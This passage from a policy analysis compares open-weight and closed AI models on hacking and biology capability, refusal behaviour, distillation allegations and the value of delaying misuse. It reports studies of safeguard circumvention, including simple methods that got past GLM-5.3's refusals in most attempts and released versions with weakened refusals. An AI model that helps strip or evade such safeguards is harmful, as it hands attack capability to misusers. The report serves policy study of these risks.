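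Another estimate is less dramatic. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index that combines many hacking tests, and places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's August release, that would put it level with models released before Mythos Preview.

| Field | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
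| General ability | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Raschka |
| Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | CAISI, in Kumari |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 probably differ because they combine different tests. The evidence that the gap has shrunk since 2025 comes mainly from AISI's figures, and if Barry's estimate is right, the gap may have stopped shrinking. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the lag in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results.

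### Less certainty about biology

The few, scattered results for biology suggest that open models are close to the leading models in ability but lag further in refusing dangerous requests. Independent evaluators who tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in 2026 found that its ability was near that of the leading models and that it refused fewer requests. CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it scored lower than the other Chinese models in the test. The graders checked whether the answers were responsive and detailed but not whether they were correct.

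Moonshot's October results for K3.1 Pro include BioMysteryBench, a biology test. ITHome lists scores of 80.6% for K3.1 Pro, 81.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, 81.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 80.0% and 79.6%. On ExploitBench, scores in the same table ranged from 54.4% to 100%.

On this evidence, a researcher who needs help with ordinary biology could use any of the six, but they may not be equally useful to someone seeking to misuse them. The test may be unable to separate models at this level, as GPQA was. Moonshot also tested the American models with their fallback in place, so weaker models presumably answered whatever the safeguards blocked, and the leading models could be further ahead than the scores suggest. And a general biology test doesn't measure the specific knowledge that developers try to withhold.

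### The distillation allegations

Shortly before the joint evaluation of Kimi K3, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3 and said it had used advanced Nvidia chips covered by American export controls. In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.AI did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Anthropic has made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba.

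The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's results fit the accusation that it was trained on Claude's answers. K3 did well on general tests and badly on exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and very little hacking, and a model trained on them would have the same gap. If this is right, a closed model's limits can carry over to its imitators.

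The evidence is only circumstantial. K3 might have been weak at exploits because Moonshot had put little effort into them. The timing also weakens the accusation, because the government's restriction meant that Fable 5 was open to the public for only about 18 days before K3 appeared on 16 July. That might have been long enough for a last round of fine-tuning, but it is too short to explain most of what K3 could do, so an accusation about older Claude models would be easier to believe.

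Any gap that K3 inherited also closed quickly. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in July, and K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% in the company's own October results. Different testers ran the two tests, but differences in method are unlikely to explain so large a rise. Similarly, in Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiments, a weaker model recovered part of a withheld ability from answers about harmless related subjects.

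### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a developer releases a model with a new hacking ability and limits it so well that misusers get no help from it. An equally capable model without limits appears six months later. Suppose also that misusers with unrestricted access would carry out ten more successful attacks a month than they can with older tools. The limit then prevents 60 attacks in the first six months and none after that, although it continues to block legitimate users. Over two years, it prevents 60 of a possible 240 additional attacks, or a quarter.

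The total is smaller if an unrestricted model that is half as useful arrives after three months. The limit then prevents ten attacks a month for the first three months and five a month for the next three, or 45 in all. The total is larger if the equally useful unrestricted model is expensive to run or hard to find, because some misusers won't switch to it.

The calculation so far leaves out what defenders do with the delay. Suppose they need *T* months to prepare and the lag is *L* months. If misusers get the ability on the first day, defenders are exposed for *T* months. If misusers get it *L* months later and defenders start preparing on the first day, defenders are exposed for *T* − *L* months, or not at all if *L* is larger. The limit shortens their exposure by *T* or *L* months, whichever is smaller.

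| Defender | Months needed to prepare | Months exposed without the limit | Months exposed with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software company repairing its product | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A hospital group replacing old systems | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| A health service developing and stockpiling a treatment | 60 | 60 | 54 |

With a lag of four months instead of six, the software company is still safe and the hospital group is exposed for eight months. However long the lag, defenders gain no preparation time if they learn about the danger only when the unrestricted model appears.

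The closest real case began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before misusers had a similar model. According to the paper, that head start ended with GLM-5.3, about five months after the announcement. How much the head start achieved depends on how many of the vulnerabilities the software's owners had fixed by then, and on how many organisations had installed the fixes.

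A limit on one model stops working once an unrestricted model catches up, but a developer that limits each new model can keep misusers permanently behind by about the time it takes others to catch up. If a stronger model comes out every four months and an unrestricted model matches each one six months later, misusers always have the abilities that the best models had six months earlier. Those abilities keep growing, so defenders have to prepare again for each generation.

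### Whether restraint spreads too

Until the autumn of 2026, leading Chinese open models gained ability much faster than they gained limits. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated malicious purpose. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same methods all failed against the safeguarded Claude models. Within days of GLM-5.3's release, several developers published versions of it with weakened refusals.

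Z.AI had nevertheless recognised the danger. In August it postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It worked with vetted security partners during the review and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before publishing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting requirement at OpenAI and Anthropic that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. By the reasoning in the table, a two-week delay would cut the software company's exposure from three months to two and a half.

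Other Chinese companies went further in November. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Alibaba presented the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a point where they could do real harm. At a conference in Wuzhen that month, a DeepSeek researcher said the company was exploring whether to restrict some of its models' abilities, according to Colville. Such restrictions could matter more than the other steps because DeepSeek's models are especially popular with hackers.

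Of these measures, Alibaba's is the hardest to undo, since users never get the weights. Tencent's and Moonshot's reductions have to keep working even after users modify the weights. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, calls the removal of attack material from training a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but says no current method can eliminate the risk.

The companies acted after a signal from the government. In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The draft could also restrict the use abroad of language models that the authorities consider "world-leading". In early November the country's main economic planning body said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

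Safety may not be the only motive. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, thinks Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets. An export rule written to protect those assets might stop a criminal in another country from downloading a capable model but leave it available to hackers inside China, including the espionage groups that already use DeepSeek. The effect would depend largely on whether the final rule treats publishing weights online as an export, and on whether companies build one reduced version for everybody or keep a stronger one in China.

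The restraint is also narrow, because the November steps concerned hacking and companies have announced much less about biology. In the biology tests, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 refused less often than American models. American oversight has gaps too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported in August that the White House's voluntary reviews for hacking risk covered certain closed models and apparently no open ones. Defenders of open models replied that these models also help stop attacks, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, thinks this benefit is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

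If restraint did spread to every capable model, it would protect the public only as long as every developer kept to it, because any developer that chose differently would give misusers the ability the other models lacked. Suppose that five developers each decide independently whether to limit hacking ability, and that each has an 80% chance of doing so. All five do it only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If all five instead follow a single rule that has an 80% chance of taking effect, every model is limited 80% of the time, even though the average developer is no more restrained than before.
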